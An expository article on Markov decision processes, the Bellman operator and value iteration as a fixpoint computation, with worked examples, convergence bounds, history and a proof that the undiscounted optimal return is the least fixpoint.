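# Value iteration and the Bellman equation as a fixpoint computation

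## Markov decision processes, the Bellman operator and three fixpoint theorems

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with uncertain outcomes. At each step, an agent in some state picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a next state, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance. Engineers use MDPs to schedule repairs and manage queues. MDPs are also the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trying actions and observing the rewards.

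The quantity of interest is the optimal return: the total reward that the agent can expect to collect from a given state if it chooses as well as possible. A state's return depends on the returns of the states that may follow it, and some of those may lead back to where the agent began. The returns therefore satisfy an equation with the same unknowns on both sides, the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. A circular equation of this kind can have exactly one solution, but it can also have none, or infinitely many. So what does it determine? The answer turns on two properties of the equation's right-hand side, one about order and one about distance, and on three classical theorems about fixpoints. (A fixpoint of a map f is a point x with f(x) = x.)

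### Processes, policies and returns

A boat owner whose boat is in harbour can either sell it for 3, which ends the process, or charter it out for 2. A chartered boat returns to harbour with probability ½ and otherwise sinks. If it returns, she faces the same choice again.

This is an MDP with two working states, harbour (h) and charter (c), and a final state. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (Baldan, Gurke and colleagues, 2025) defines a finite MDP as a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and R(s,a,s′) ≥ 0 is the reward for that step. For each s and a, the probabilities add up to 1 if a is available in s, and to 0 otherwise. A state without available actions is final, and the process stops there. Only the mean reward of a step matters for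 expected returns, so we write r(s,a) for the sum over s′ of T(s,a,s′) · R(s,a,s′).

A policy fixes one action for each non-final state. In a finite MDP, some policy of this kind is optimal even among rules that depend on the whole past or on a coin toss. The boat's owner has two policies, to sell or to charter.

A reward that arrives after t steps has weight γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ < 1 the return is always finite, because the rewards are bounded and their weights shrink geometrically. With γ = 1 every reward counts in full, so the return may be infinite. For the boat it is still finite. Selling brings 3, while chartering whenever the boat is in harbour brings 2 + ½·2 + ¼·2 + … = 4, so the owner should charter.

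Discounting can reverse that advice. The boat takes two steps to come back and does so half the time, so with γ = ½ each charter fee counts ½ · γ² = ⅛ as much as the one before. Chartering is then worth 2/(1 − ⅛), about 2.29, and selling is better. Selling becomes the better choice when γ falls below √(2/3), roughly 0.82. The discount factor is thus part of the problem and cannot be added merely to keep the sums finite. Baldan and colleagues remark that discounting has no place in some problems, for instance when the return stands for the probability that some event ever happens.

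### The Bellman operator

Write v for a vector with one non-negative number v(s) for each state. The Bellman operator f turns v into a new vector:

f(v)(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · sum over s′ of T(s,a,s′) v(s′) ]

Here a ranges over the actions available in s, and f(v)(s) is 0 if s is a final state. Otherwise, f(v)(s) is the best the agent can expect if it makes one move from s and then receives the value v(s′) of the state s′ it reaches. The Bellman equation is v = f(v).

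For the boat without discounting, f(v)(h) = max(3, 2 + v(c)) and f(v)(c) = ½ v(h). The equation has exactly one solution, the vector (4, 2), with the harbour's value first. This vector solves it because max(3, 2 + 2) is 4 and half of 4 is 2.

Value iteration applies f repeatedly. If it starts from the zero vector, the result after k applications is the best expected return over k steps, as Van Roy (2025) explains in *Value Iteration*. For the boat, the results are (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1.5), (3.5, 1.5), (3.5, 1.75), (3.75, 1.75) and so on, which converge to (4, 2) but never reach it. Chartering first beats selling at the third application. An owner with only two steps left should sell, because a boat sent out on charter would return too late to earn anything more.

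Two variants of f are common. The first fixes a policy π and replaces the maximum with the action that π prescribes, which gives a linear map f_π whose fixpoint equation describes the return of π. In every state, f(v) is the largest of the values f_π(v) over all policies π. As Bertsekas (2022) points out in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, this holds because the choice in one state does not constrain the choice in another, so the best actions for each state together form a policy. The second variant, common in reinforcement learning, keeps a number q(s,a) for each pair of state and action, the return from taking a now and choosing optimally afterwards. The value of s is then the largest q(s,a), and the corresponding operator has the same order and distance properties as f.

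### Monotone and non-expansive

We can compare two vectors by order or by distance. We write u ≤ v when u(s) ≤ v(s) in every state s. This order is partial because neither of (3, 1) and (2, 2) lies below the other. The supremum metric ‖u − v‖ is the largest difference between u(s) and v(s) in any state.

The Bellman operator is monotone, which means that u ≤ v implies f(u) ≤ f(v). For a fixed state and action, the successors' values enter the bracket with nonnegative weights γ · T(s,a,s′), so replacing u by the larger v cannot lower the bracket. This holds for every action, so the maximum over actions cannot go down either.

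The operator is also non-expansive: f(u) and f(v) are never further apart than u and v. Let d = ‖u − v‖, so that u(s′) ≤ v(s′) + d for every s′. Averaging over the successors preserves the inequality, because the probabilities add up to 1, and the discount factor shrinks the surplus to γd. Hence for every action

r(s,a) + γ · sum of T(s,a,s′) u(s′) ≤ r(s,a) + γ · sum of T(s,a,s′) v(s′) + γd.

Taking the maximum over a on both sides yields f(u)(s) ≤ f(v)(s) + γd. Exchanging u and v gives the opposite bound, and both bounds are trivial in final states. So ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ γ‖u − v‖. Van Roy proves this inequality for γ < 1, where it makes f a contraction, a map that shrinks every distance by a fixed factor below 1. The same argument works for γ = 1, but it shows only that f does not increase distances.

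Non-expansiveness alone guarantees neither that a fixpoint exists nor that it is unique. Without discounting, a state whose only action leads back to itself with reward 1 has the operator x ↦ x + 1. This map is monotone and preserves distances, but it has no fixpoint among the real numbers. If the reward is 0 instead, the operator is x ↦ x, and every real number is a fixpoint.

### Banach's theorem: contraction

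Stefan Banach's theorem applies to a contraction f on a complete metric space, where every sequence whose members draw arbitrarily close to one another has a limit. *Such a map has exactly one fixpoint, and applying f repeatedly converges to it from every starting point.* This holds because f multiplies distances by at most some q < 1, so the steps of the iteration shrink at least as fast as the powers of q. The sequence therefore has a limit, which f leaves unchanged. Two fixpoints at distance d would satisfy d ≤ qd, which forces d = 0.

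Real vectors form a complete space under the supremum metric, and so do the non-negative ones. The Bellman equation of every discounted MDP therefore has exactly one solution, and one can estimate in advance how many rounds value iteration will take to get close to it.

The theorem also covers power contractions, maps that become contractions after a fixed number of applications. In the boat example without discounting, f is a power contraction but not a contraction. It sends (4, 2) and (4, 3), which are at distance 1, to (4, 2) and (5, 2), which are also at distance 1. Applying f twice sends v(h) to max(3, 2 + ½v(h)) and v(c) to ½ · max(3, 2 + v(c)), which at least halves the distance between any two vectors. The chance of sinking has the effect of a discount factor, but only after two applications. Baldan and colleagues show that an undiscounted MDP is always a power contraction if no policy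 lets the agent avoid the final states forever. The one-state loops violate that condition, and Banach's theorem does not apply to them.

### The theorems of Knaster–Tarski and Kleene: order

The Bellman operator is monotone even when it is not a contraction. The two theorems that use monotonicity apply to complete lattices, which are ordered sets in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The interval [0, 1] is a complete lattice, but the set of natural numbers is not, because no natural number is an upper bound for the whole set. Eggert (2023) states both theorems in the form needed here in *Fixpoint Checks and Computations for Behavioural Metrics and Games*.

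The Knaster–Tarski theorem requires only that f be monotone. *A monotone map on a complete lattice has a least fixpoint μf, and μf is the greatest lower bound of all pre-fixpoints*, the points u with f(u) ≤ u. To prove this, let m be that greatest lower bound. Any pre-fixpoint u satisfies m ≤ u, hence f(m) ≤ f(u) ≤ u. So f(m) is also a lower bound of the pre-fixpoints, and therefore f(m) ≤ m. Applying f to both sides gives f(f(m)) ≤ f(m), so f(m) is a pre-fixpoint and m ≤ f(m). Thus m is a fixpoint, and it is the least one because every fixpoint is a pre-fixpoint. The theorem also gives a way to verify upper bounds on μf, since any u with f(u) ≤ u is one, and checking this takes a single application of f.

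Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved the theorem for arbitrary complete lattices. Bronisław Knaster had published the special case of lattices of sets in 1928, according to PlanetMath's *Tarski-Knaster theorem*. Davis (1955), in *A Characterization of Complete Lattices*, answered a question of Tarski's by showing that completeness is necessary, since a lattice on which every monotone map has a fixpoint must be complete.

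The Knaster–Tarski theorem locates the least fixpoint but gives no practical way to compute it. Stephen Kleene's theorem gives one, under the additional assumption that the map is continuous. A monotone map f is continuous in the order-theoretic sense if, for every increasing sequence x₀ ≤ x₁ ≤ …, f maps the least upper bound of the sequence to the least upper bound of the values f(xₙ). *For a continuous monotone map f on a complete lattice, the sequence ⊥, f(⊥), f(f(⊥)), … increases to μf*, where ⊥ is the least element of the lattice.

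Without continuity, the iteration can converge to a point that is not a fixpoint. On [0, 1], let f(x) = ¼ + x/2 for x < ½ and f(x) = 1 for x ≥ ½. This map is monotone, and iterating from 0 gives ¼, ⅜, 7/16 and so on, with limit ½. But f(½) = 1, and the only fixpoint is 1. Continuing the iteration from the limit fixes this. Cousot and Cousot (1979), in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, made this a general method, in which the iteration may have to pass through many such limits. This is unnecessary for the Bellman operator because it is non-expansive and therefore continuous. If xₙ comes close to x, then f(xₙ) comes at least as close to f(x).

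The non-negative real vectors have no largest element, so they are not a complete lattice, and a monotone map on them may have no fixpoint, as x ↦ x + 1 shows. Baldan, Gurke and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Fixpoints of Learned Functions*, therefore allow ∞ as a value and extend f accordingly. The extended map is continuous, so Kleene's theorem applies, and f has a fixpoint among the real vectors exactly when the least fixpoint of the extended map is finite in every state. For x ↦ x + 1, the iteration gives 0, 1, 2, … with limit ∞, which is the total reward of an agent that earns 1 at every step forever. For x ↦ x, it stays at 0, the correct total for an agent that earns nothing, although every other value is also a fixpoint.

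We can also stay within the real numbers. In their 2025 paper, Baldan and colleagues prove that a monotone map f on the non-negative real vectors has a least fixpoint whenever it has any fixpoint. If x* is a fixpoint and 0 ≤ u ≤ x*, then 0 ≤ f(u) ≤ f(x*) = x*, so f maps the box between 0 and x* into itself. The box is a complete lattice, so by Knaster–Tarski f has a least fixpoint in it. This fixpoint also lies below any fixpoint y outside the box. By monotonicity, the componentwise minimum of x* and y is a pre-fixpoint, and it lies in the box, so the least fixpoint in the box is below it and hence below y.

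For an undiscounted MDP with finite returns, the Bellman equation always has a least solution, which is the optimal return, and value iteration from zero converges to it from below. However, Kleene's theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it guarantees convergence to the least solution only when the iteration starts at the bottom element. For example, the least fixpoint of x ↦ x is 0, but an iteration that starts at 5 stays at 5.

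### How the fixpoint view arose

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) presented dynamic programming as a theory of decisions made in many stages. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957), a paper for the RAND Corporation, gave the model its name. Bellman was motivated by the problem of maintaining a machine with several hidden sources of failure. The state records how many items the machine has produced since each source was last examined, and at every stage the operator decides whether to inspect, replace parts or carry on. Bellman wrote down the recurrence that value iteration follows, without a discount factor, but did not seek a fixpoint of f. He assumed that every state can follow every other with at least some fixed positive probability, so that the process never ends, and proved that the return over N steps grows in proportion to N.

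The link to fixpoint theory is slightly older than that paper. Bertsekas traces it to Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 used a contraction argument to analyse a two-player game that moves from state to state. In 1965 David Blackwell, in *Discounted Dynamic Programming*, reduced the argument to two conditions that are easy to check. A map f is a contraction if it is monotone and if, for some γ < 1, adding any constant c ≥ 0 to the value of every state raises f by at most γc. To prove this, let d be the distance between u and v. Then u ≤ v + d, so f(u) ≤ f(v + d) ≤ f(v) + γd. This is the proof given above for the Bellman operator, without the probabilities.

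Denardo, in *Contraction Mappings in the Theory Underlying Dynamic Programming* (1967), dropped the MDP altogether and kept only the abstract properties of the operator. He found that contraction alone ensures that the equation has a unique solution, but he also needed monotonicity to show that this solution is the optimal return. An example from Bertsekas shows why. Restated with rewards instead of costs, and with γ = ½, it has two states, x and y. In y the agent receives either 0 or −10. In x it chooses between 1 + ½v(x) and −½v(y). The operator is a contraction with factor ½, and its only fixpoint has v(y) = 0 and v(x) = 2. But an agent that takes the −10 in y can get 5 in x by choosing the second option. The operator is not monotone, because raising v(y) lowers the value of that option. This cannot happen in an MDP, where successors' values never have negative weights.

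Models that rely on monotonicity alone appeared in the 1970s. Bertsekas published two of them, in 1975 and 1977, based on the undiscounted problems that Blackwell and Ralph Strauch had studied in the 1960s. A recent textbook from QuantEcon, an open-source project for computational economics, builds its general theory on order-theoretic assumptions instead of contraction, on the grounds that the operators of dynamic programming nearly always preserve order, even when they do not contract.

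## A machine-repair problem: when there is only one fixpoint

A factory has one machine, which is either working (w) or broken (b). While it works, the operator can run it, which earns 1 but breaks it with probability 0.1, or service it, which earns only 0.8 but never breaks it. A broken machine earns nothing. The operator can repair it, so that it works again at the next step, or leave it as it is. With discount factor γ = 0.9, the Bellman operator is

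f(v)(w) = max(1 + 0.81 v(w) + 0.09 v(b), 0.8 + 0.9 v(w))

f(v)(b) = max(0.9 v(w), 0.9 v(b))

where the first option in each line is to run or to repair. Starting from zero, value iteration gives (1, 0), (1.81, 0.9), (2.5471, 1.629) and so on, with the working state first.

By Banach's theorem the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, so any vector that satisfies it is that solution, however we find it. Suppose that running and repairing are the best actions. Then v(b) = 0.9 v(w) and v(w) = 1 + 0.891 v(w), which gives v(w) = 1/0.109, about 9.17, and v(b) about 8.26. At these values, servicing is worth 9.06, less than the 9.17 from running, and leaving the machine broken is worth 7.43, less than the 8.26 from repairing. Running and repairing are therefore the best actions, and (9.17, 8.26) is the solution.

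In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) derives the optimal return and an optimal policy from this solution. The argument needs both contraction and monotonicity. Let v* be the solution and π the policy that runs and repairs. Since π attains the maximum at v*, f_π(v*) = v*. The map f_π is also a contraction, so v* is its only fixpoint and hence the return of π. Any other policy π′ satisfies f_π′(v*) ≤ f(v*) = v*. Because f_π′ is monotone, applying it repeatedly to v* preserves the inequality, and the results converge to the return of π′, which is therefore at most v* in every state.

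### How many updates the values need

As shown earlier, one update multiplies the distance between two vectors by at most γ, here 0.9. No smaller factor works, because adding 1 to both values raises both outputs of f by exactly 0.9.

Write vₖ for the result after k updates. Since f leaves v* unchanged, it follows that ‖v* − vₖ‖ ≤ γᵏ ‖v* − v₀‖. This is of little use while v* is unknown, but the first update is enough to bound the initial distance:

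‖v* − v₀‖ ≤ ‖v* − v₁‖ + ‖v₁ − v₀‖ ≤ γ‖v* − v₀‖ + ‖v₁ − v₀‖

Hence ‖v* − v₀‖ ≤ ‖v₁ − v₀‖/(1 − γ), and we get a bound that is available in advance:

‖v* − vₖ‖ ≤ γᵏ/(1 − γ) · ‖v₁ − v₀‖

The same reasoning with vₖ₋₁ as the starting point gives a bound from the last change:

‖v* − vₖ‖ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · ‖vₖ − vₖ₋₁‖

Suppose we want the machine's values to within 0.01. The initial distance from the solution is 9.17, and 9.17 · 0.9ᵏ first falls below 0.01 at k = 65, so 65 updates are enough. If we don't know the solution, we have to plan with the bound available after the first update. This bound is 10 · 0.9ᵏ because the first change is 1, and it gives 66 updates. The bound based on the last change lets us stop after 65, when the true error is 0.0096.

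The factor γ/(1 − γ) in that last bound is 9 here, and a rule that stops once the values change by less than 0.01 would stop after 44 updates with an error of almost 0.09. With γ = 0.999, the factor would be 999.

The number of updates also grows quickly as γ approaches 1. If the first change is 1, the bound in advance guarantees an error of at most ε once

k ≥ ln(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / (−ln γ)

For ε = 0.01 this gives 66 updates with γ = 0.9, 917 with γ = 0.99 and 11,508 with γ = 0.999. Since −ln γ is close to 1 − γ, each additional 9 in γ makes the error shrink about ten times more slowly. It also makes the values about ten times larger, which accounts for the logarithm in the numerator. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013; first presented in 1995) uses a family of three-state processes to show that value iteration can need a number of updates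 proportional to 1/(1 − γ) · log(1/(1 − γ)) before it produces the optimal policy.

For the machine, however, nearly all this work goes into a single number. In the fourth update the two values rise by 0.66266 and 0.66339. They are still about 6 below the solution, but by almost the same amount in both states. We can exploit this. Let m and M be the smallest and the largest change in the k-th update. Because the process has no final states, adding a constant c to every value raises f by exactly γc. From vₖ ≤ vₖ₋₁ + M it follows that vₖ₊₁ ≤ vₖ + γM, then vₖ₊₂ ≤ vₖ₊₁ + γ²M, and so on. Adding up these steps, and doing the same with m from below, we obtain

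vₖ + γm/(1 − γ) ≤ v* ≤ vₖ + γM/(1 − γ)

in every state. After four updates this places v(w) between 9.1737 and 9.1803 and v(b) between 8.2563 and 8.2629. Both intervals are narrower than 0.01, and plain value iteration needs 65 updates for that accuracy. The width of the intervals depends on M − m, the span of the change, which in this example shrinks by a factor of 0.1γ with each update. With γ = 0.99 and 0.999 it takes five and six updates to get intervals of width 0.01.

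The span shrinks fast here because, under the optimal policy, a machine that starts broken and one that starts working will soon be in the same condition. In other processes, where two states lead to separate futures, their errors need not move together, and the span may shrink no faster than the error.

### When the policy is right

An operator may only want to know what to do. Repairing and leaving are tied at 0 in the first update, but from the second update on, the maximising actions are to run and to repair, which is the optimal policy. The values after the second update are (1.81, 0.9), still more than 7 too low.

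Recognising that the policy is good takes longer. Let π be the policy that attains the maximum in the k-th update, so that vₖ = f_π(vₖ₋₁). Then vₖ is also the result of one update towards the return of π, so the bound from the last change limits the distance from vₖ to both v* and the return of π. Therefore v* and the return of π differ by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the change. Littman and colleagues give the corresponding stopping rule, which is to stop once the change is at most ε(1 − γ)/(2γ), so that the policy loses at most ε in any state. For the machine with ε = 0.01, this takes 72 updates.

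The span gives a better rule, because the lower bound vₖ + γm/(1 − γ) holds for the return of π as well. The loss is then at most γ/(1 − γ) · (M − m), which is below 0.01 after four updates. Feinberg and He (2020), in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, analyse value iteration with this rule. For a start at zero they show that it stops after at most

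ln((1 − γ)ε/R) / ln γ

updates, rounded up, where R is the difference between the best one-step rewards in the most and the least profitable state. For the machine R = 1, and the formula gives 66. The bound grows with γ, but the true number need not. In one of their examples with ε = 0.02, the algorithm takes four updates at γ = 0.47 and three at γ = 0.48.

They also give a sharper bound, in which the span shrinks by a factor of γδ instead of γ. Here δ is 1 minus the smallest overlap between the successor distributions of any two state-action pairs. Running, servicing and repairing all lead to the working state with probability at least 0.9, so with only these three actions δ would be 0.1, and γδ would match the observed factor of 0.09. But repairing and leaving have no successor in common, so δ = 1 and the sharper bound is no better than the original. The leaving action has this effect on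 the bound even though it is clearly a bad choice and does not slow the calculation.

Value iteration also finds exactly optimal policies after finitely many updates whenever γ < 1. At v*, every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by some positive amount, so once the values are close enough to v*, no suboptimal action can attain the maximum. This is the classical turnpike theorem, and Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, calls the smallest sufficient number of updates the turnpike integer. An agent with more steps than that left can act as if the process went on forever.

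Feinberg and Huang (2013) show in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* that this number has no upper limit, even with three states and a fixed γ. In the first state of their example, the agent chooses between an income and a single payment. The income leads to a state that pays 1 at every step from then on, so for γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The payment is 9(1 − e^(−M)) for some M > 0, with nothing after it, so the income is always the better choice.

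After j updates from zero, the income-paying state has accumulated j rewards, so the income is worth only 9(1 − 0.9ʲ) in the next update. This is less than the payment until 0.9ʲ ≤ e^(−M), which happens when j is about 9.5M. The optimal action first appears in the 66th update if the payment is 8.99, and in the 153rd if the payment is 8.999999. By making M large enough, we can delay it as long as we like.

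Feinberg and Huang offer the agent several payments of this kind and let the largest M grow exponentially with the total number of actions m. Value iteration then needs more than eᵐ/(−ln γ) updates to find an optimal policy. So even for fixed γ, no polynomial in the numbers of states and actions bounds the number of arithmetic operations it needs, which means that value iteration is not strongly polynomial for this task.

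The extra actions have little effect in this construction, though, because the choice is only ever between the largest payment and the income. The delay comes from the number of digits needed to distinguish them. This agrees with the upper bound Tseng proved in 1990, which is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/(1 − γ), and the number of bits needed to write down the problem.

Policy iteration, the main alternative to value iteration, avoids this difficulty. It computes the exact return of the current policy by solving a system of linear equations, then switches to a better action in each state that has one. Here it would find at once that the income-paying state is worth 10 and that 0.9 · 10 is more than 8.999999. Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor, although each round takes more computation than a round of value iteration.

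In practice the example is less worrying than it sounds, because an agent who wrongly takes the 8.999999 loses only one millionth. Feinberg and Huang's example requires more updates than Feinberg and He's bound, but the extra updates serve to distinguish policies that are almost equally good.

In *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point*, Lee (2026) asks what determines when the policy becomes permanently optimal. Let q(s,a) be the estimated value of taking action a in state s, and let Δ be the smallest difference in true value between the best action in a state and a suboptimal one. Once every q(s,a) is within less than Δ/2 of its true value, only optimal actions can have the highest estimate in their state. The contraction factor gives an upper bound on the number of updates this takes. For the machine, Δ is about 0.117, the advantage of running over servicing, and the bound is 48 updates. For the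 payment of 8.999999, the bound is 160 updates.

The second figure is close to the true number, 153, but the first is far above the true number, 2. Lee's explanation is that the usual bound counts errors that cannot affect the policy. Adding the same constant to every q(s,a) leaves the order of the actions unchanged, so the relevant distance is to the line of all vectors q* + c, where c is any constant, rather than to q* itself. At any point less than Δ/2 from this line, every maximising action is optimal. Lee proves that the iterates cannot leave this region once they have entered it, because each update there multiplies the distance to the line by at most γ. In the machine example, this distance is 0.87 at the start, 0.41 after the first update and 0.037 after the second. Since Δ/2 is 0.059, the iterates enter the region at the second update, which is also when the policy settles.

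The iterates can approach the line faster than at rate γ, depending on how well the process mixes. Lee derives a rate that holds whatever policies the updates go through, and proves that it is below γ if, for some number L, any two state-action pairs can both reach a common pair in L steps under every sequence of L policies. Neither of our two examples meets this condition. An operator who services a working machine and leaves a broken one alone keeps those two states apart forever, and the two end states of Feinberg and Huang's process also stay apart.

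Once the policy has settled, the other policies no longer affect convergence. If the optimal policy is unique, the distance to the line shrinks in the long run by a factor of γ|λ₂| per iteration, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of that policy's transition matrix. For the machine, λ₂ = −0.1, which again gives a factor of 0.09. For the choice between income and payment, λ₂ = 1, so the factor is γ. A three-state process that Lee simulates falls between these two cases, with a factor of about 0.53 at γ = 0.95.

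### Certain termination instead of discounting

Now drop the discount factor and consider a machine that wears out. A new machine (n) earns 1 and becomes old. An old machine (o) earns 1, after which its owner either scraps it or renews it, with probability ½ each. There is nothing to decide, so the Bellman operator is simply

f(v)(n) = 1 + v(o), f(v)(o) = 1 + ½ v(n)

Its only fixpoint has v(n) = 4 and v(o) = 3. Since the machine earns 1 at every step, these values are also the expected numbers of steps until it reaches the scrapyard.

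One update is not a contraction, because two vectors that differ by d only in the old state have images that differ by d in the new state. Two updates together map v(n) to 2 + ½ v(n) and v(o) to 3/2 + ½ v(o), which halves every distance. The operator is therefore a power contraction, like that of the boat in harbour, and Banach's theorem applies. Baldan and colleagues attribute the number of updates needed to shrink distances to the longest of the shortest paths from each state to a final state. Here that path has two steps, from a new machine to the scrapyard.

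We can also get a contraction in a single update by measuring distance differently. We divide the difference in each state by the expected number of remaining steps from that state, 4 for a new machine and 3 for an old one, and take the larger quotient. If this weighted distance between two vectors is t, they differ by at most 4t in the new state and 3t in the old one. After one update, they differ by at most 3t in the new state and ½ · 4t = 2t in the old one. Dividing these bounds by 4 and 3 gives ¾t and ⅔t, so each update multiplies the weighted distance by at most ¾. The update for the boat in harbour is a contraction under the same weights, because an owner who always charters the boat out expects 4 more steps from harbour and 3 from charter.

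The error bounds carry over with ¾ in place of γ. Starting from zero, the initial weighted distance is 1, so after k updates the error is at most 4 · (¾)ᵏ in the new state and 3 · (¾)ᵏ in the old one. This guarantees an error of at most 0.01 after 21 updates, though the iteration reaches it after 18. The expected remaining times are convenient weights but not the best ones. Weights of √2 for the new state and 1 for the old one give a factor of 1/√2, about 0.71, which is the average factor by which the error shrinks per update.

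The construction works for every finite MDP in which each policy terminates with probability 1. Let w(s) be the longest expected time to termination from s that any policy can achieve. This is itself an optimal return, with reward 1 for every step, and it satisfies

w(s) = 1 + max over a of [ sum over s′ of T(s,a,s′) w(s′) ]

for every non-final state s. So for each action the expected value of w after the step is at most w(s) − 1. If W is the largest w(s), this is at most (1 − 1/W) · w(s). Now suppose that u and v differ by at most t · w(s′) in every state s′, and by nothing in final states. Then for every action in s the expected difference after the step is at most (1 − 1/W) · t · w(s), and taking the maximum over actions does not increase it. The Bellman operator is a contraction with factor 1 − 1/W in the supremum metric with weights w. For the wearing machine W = 4, which gives ¾. If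 its owner scrapped an old machine with probability 0.01 instead of ½, W would be 200 and the factor 0.995. Slow termination has the same effect as a discount factor close to 1.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991) state the general result in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, which treats the problem of reaching a destination at the lowest expected cost. They call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every state. If every policy that fixes one action per state is proper, the operator is a contraction in some weighted supremum metric. They cite a proof by Veinott, who attributed it to A. J. Hoffman, and a shorter one by Tseng.

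Their main theorem also allows some improper policies, provided that each of these has infinite cost from at least one state and that at least one proper policy exists. The fixpoint is still unique, and value iteration still converges to it from every starting point, but the operator may no longer be a contraction. They give an example with a single state, where stopping costs 2 and waiting costs 1. The operator is x ↦ min(1 + x, 2), and its only fixpoint is 2. Two starting values below 1 remain equally far apart after an update, and giving the state a different weight does not change that. Starting from −100, value iteration increases the value by 1 per update and reaches 2 after 102 updates. From −1000 it takes 1002 updates, so the distance to the fixpoint does not shrink by a fixed factor each time.

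This extension does not help when rewards are non-negative. A policy that runs forever then earns zero at worst, never minus infinity, so the condition holds only if no policy runs forever. With such rewards, the guarantee of a unique fixpoint applies only to processes without end components, which are sets of states in which the agent can stay forever.

Discounting is a special case of certain termination. Any process with discount factor γ < 1 and no final states can be converted into an undiscounted process that stops with probability 1 − γ after each reward and otherwise continues as before. The probability of moving from s to s′ under action a becomes γ · T(s,a,s′), so the Bellman operator is the same. A reward t steps ahead keeps its full value, but the agent receives it only if the process has survived t times, which has probability γᵗ.

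Every policy terminates in the changed process, and the expected remaining time in every state is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for the repairable machine with γ = 0.9. Since all weights are equal, the weighted metric is a constant multiple of the ordinary supremum metric, and the factor 1 − 1/W is 1 − (1 − γ) = γ.

There is also a way back, from termination to discounting. Divide the value of each state by its weight, so that x(n) = v(n)/4 and x(o) = v(o)/3. The equations for the wearing machine become

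x(n) = ¼ + ¾ x(o), x(o) = ⅓ + ⅔ x(n)

This process alternates forever between its two states, with a discount factor of ¾ in one and ⅔ in the other. Littman and colleagues, citing a 1970 book by Derman, note that under reasonable assumptions, minimising the expected cost to a target and minimising discounted cost are equivalent as computational problems.

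## Two states in a loop without discounting: why the return is the least fixpoint

In state A, an agent can exit with a reward of 2, which ends the process, or move to state B for nothing. From B it can only go back to A, also for nothing. Without discounting, the return is 2 in both states, because the agent can collect the 2 once from either of them and there is nothing else to earn. Baldan and colleagues use this process to show how the Bellman equation can have wrong solutions. Its operator is

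f(v)(A) = max(2, v(B)), f(v)(B) = v(A)

A fixpoint must have the same value c in both states, and c = max(2, c) holds for every c ≥ 2. So (2, 2), (5, 5) and (1000, 1000) are all fixpoints. In (5, 5), state A has the value 5 because the agent can move to B, and B has the value 5 because the agent can move to A. No step gives a reward of 5, but the equation only relates the values of neighbouring states, so it does not rule out (5, 5).

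The result of value iteration therefore depends on where it starts:

| Start | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates | 4 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| (5, 0) | (2, 5) | (5, 2) | (2, 5) | (5, 2) |

Two updates turn any start (x, y) into (max(2, x), max(2, y)), and each further update swaps the two entries. The iteration therefore reaches (2, 2) exactly when neither starting value exceeds 2, because a larger value never shrinks. With γ = 0.9 it would shrink with every update, and the iteration from (5, 5) would reach the only fixpoint, (2, 1.8), after ten updates. But this fixpoint solves a different problem, in which a reward loses value while the agent walks from B to A.

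### Proof that the return is the least fixpoint

*In a finite MDP with non-negative rewards and no discounting, the optimal return is the least fixpoint of the Bellman operator on vectors with entries in [0, ∞], and value iteration from zero increases to it.*

The proof has to cover rules that depend on the past and on the number of steps left, because the best choice with two steps left can differ from the best choice with three, as in the boat example. Let Rₙ(σ, s) be the expected reward of the first n steps from state s under such a rule σ.

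We first show by induction that fⁿ(0)(s) is the largest possible Rₙ(σ, s). For n = 0 both are 0. Suppose the claim holds for n, and let the agent take action a in s with n + 1 steps left. It earns r(s,a) on average and arrives in some s′ with n steps left, where it can expect at most fⁿ(0)(s′). Its expected total is at most r(s,a) plus the average of fⁿ(0)(s′), which is at most fⁿ⁺¹(0)(s). It attains this bound by choosing the maximising action and then following a best n-step rule. The induction step uses monotonicity, because a better continuation must never lower the total. It fails in the earlier example, where v(y) has a negative weight.

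Since the rewards are non-negative, 0 ≤ f(0). Because f is monotone, applying it n times to both sides gives fⁿ(0) ≤ fⁿ⁺¹(0), so the iterates never decrease.

Next we pass from n steps to infinitely many. Because the rewards are non-negative, Rₙ(σ, s) never falls as n grows, so the return of σ is the supremum of these numbers over n. The optimal return v* is then

v*(s) = sup over σ of sup over n of Rₙ(σ, s) = sup over n of sup over σ of Rₙ(σ, s) = sup over n of fⁿ(0)(s)

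We can exchange the two suprema because either order gives the least upper bound of the same set of numbers. Apart from the induction, this step requires only that the rewards be non-negative.

Because f is continuous, it maps v*, the limit of the increasing sequence fⁿ(0), to the limit of fⁿ⁺¹(0). The second sequence is the first without its initial term, so both have the same limit and f(v*) = v*.

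Let u ≥ 0 be any pre-fixpoint, so that f(u) ≤ u. From 0 ≤ u and monotonicity we get f(0) ≤ f(u) ≤ u, then f²(0) ≤ f(u) ≤ u, and so on. Every iterate lies below u, so v* does too. Since every fixpoint is a pre-fixpoint, v* is the least fixpoint.

The iteration also converges to v* from any starting point x with 0 ≤ x ≤ v*, because fⁿ(0) ≤ fⁿ(x) ≤ v* for every n and fⁿ(0) converges to v*.

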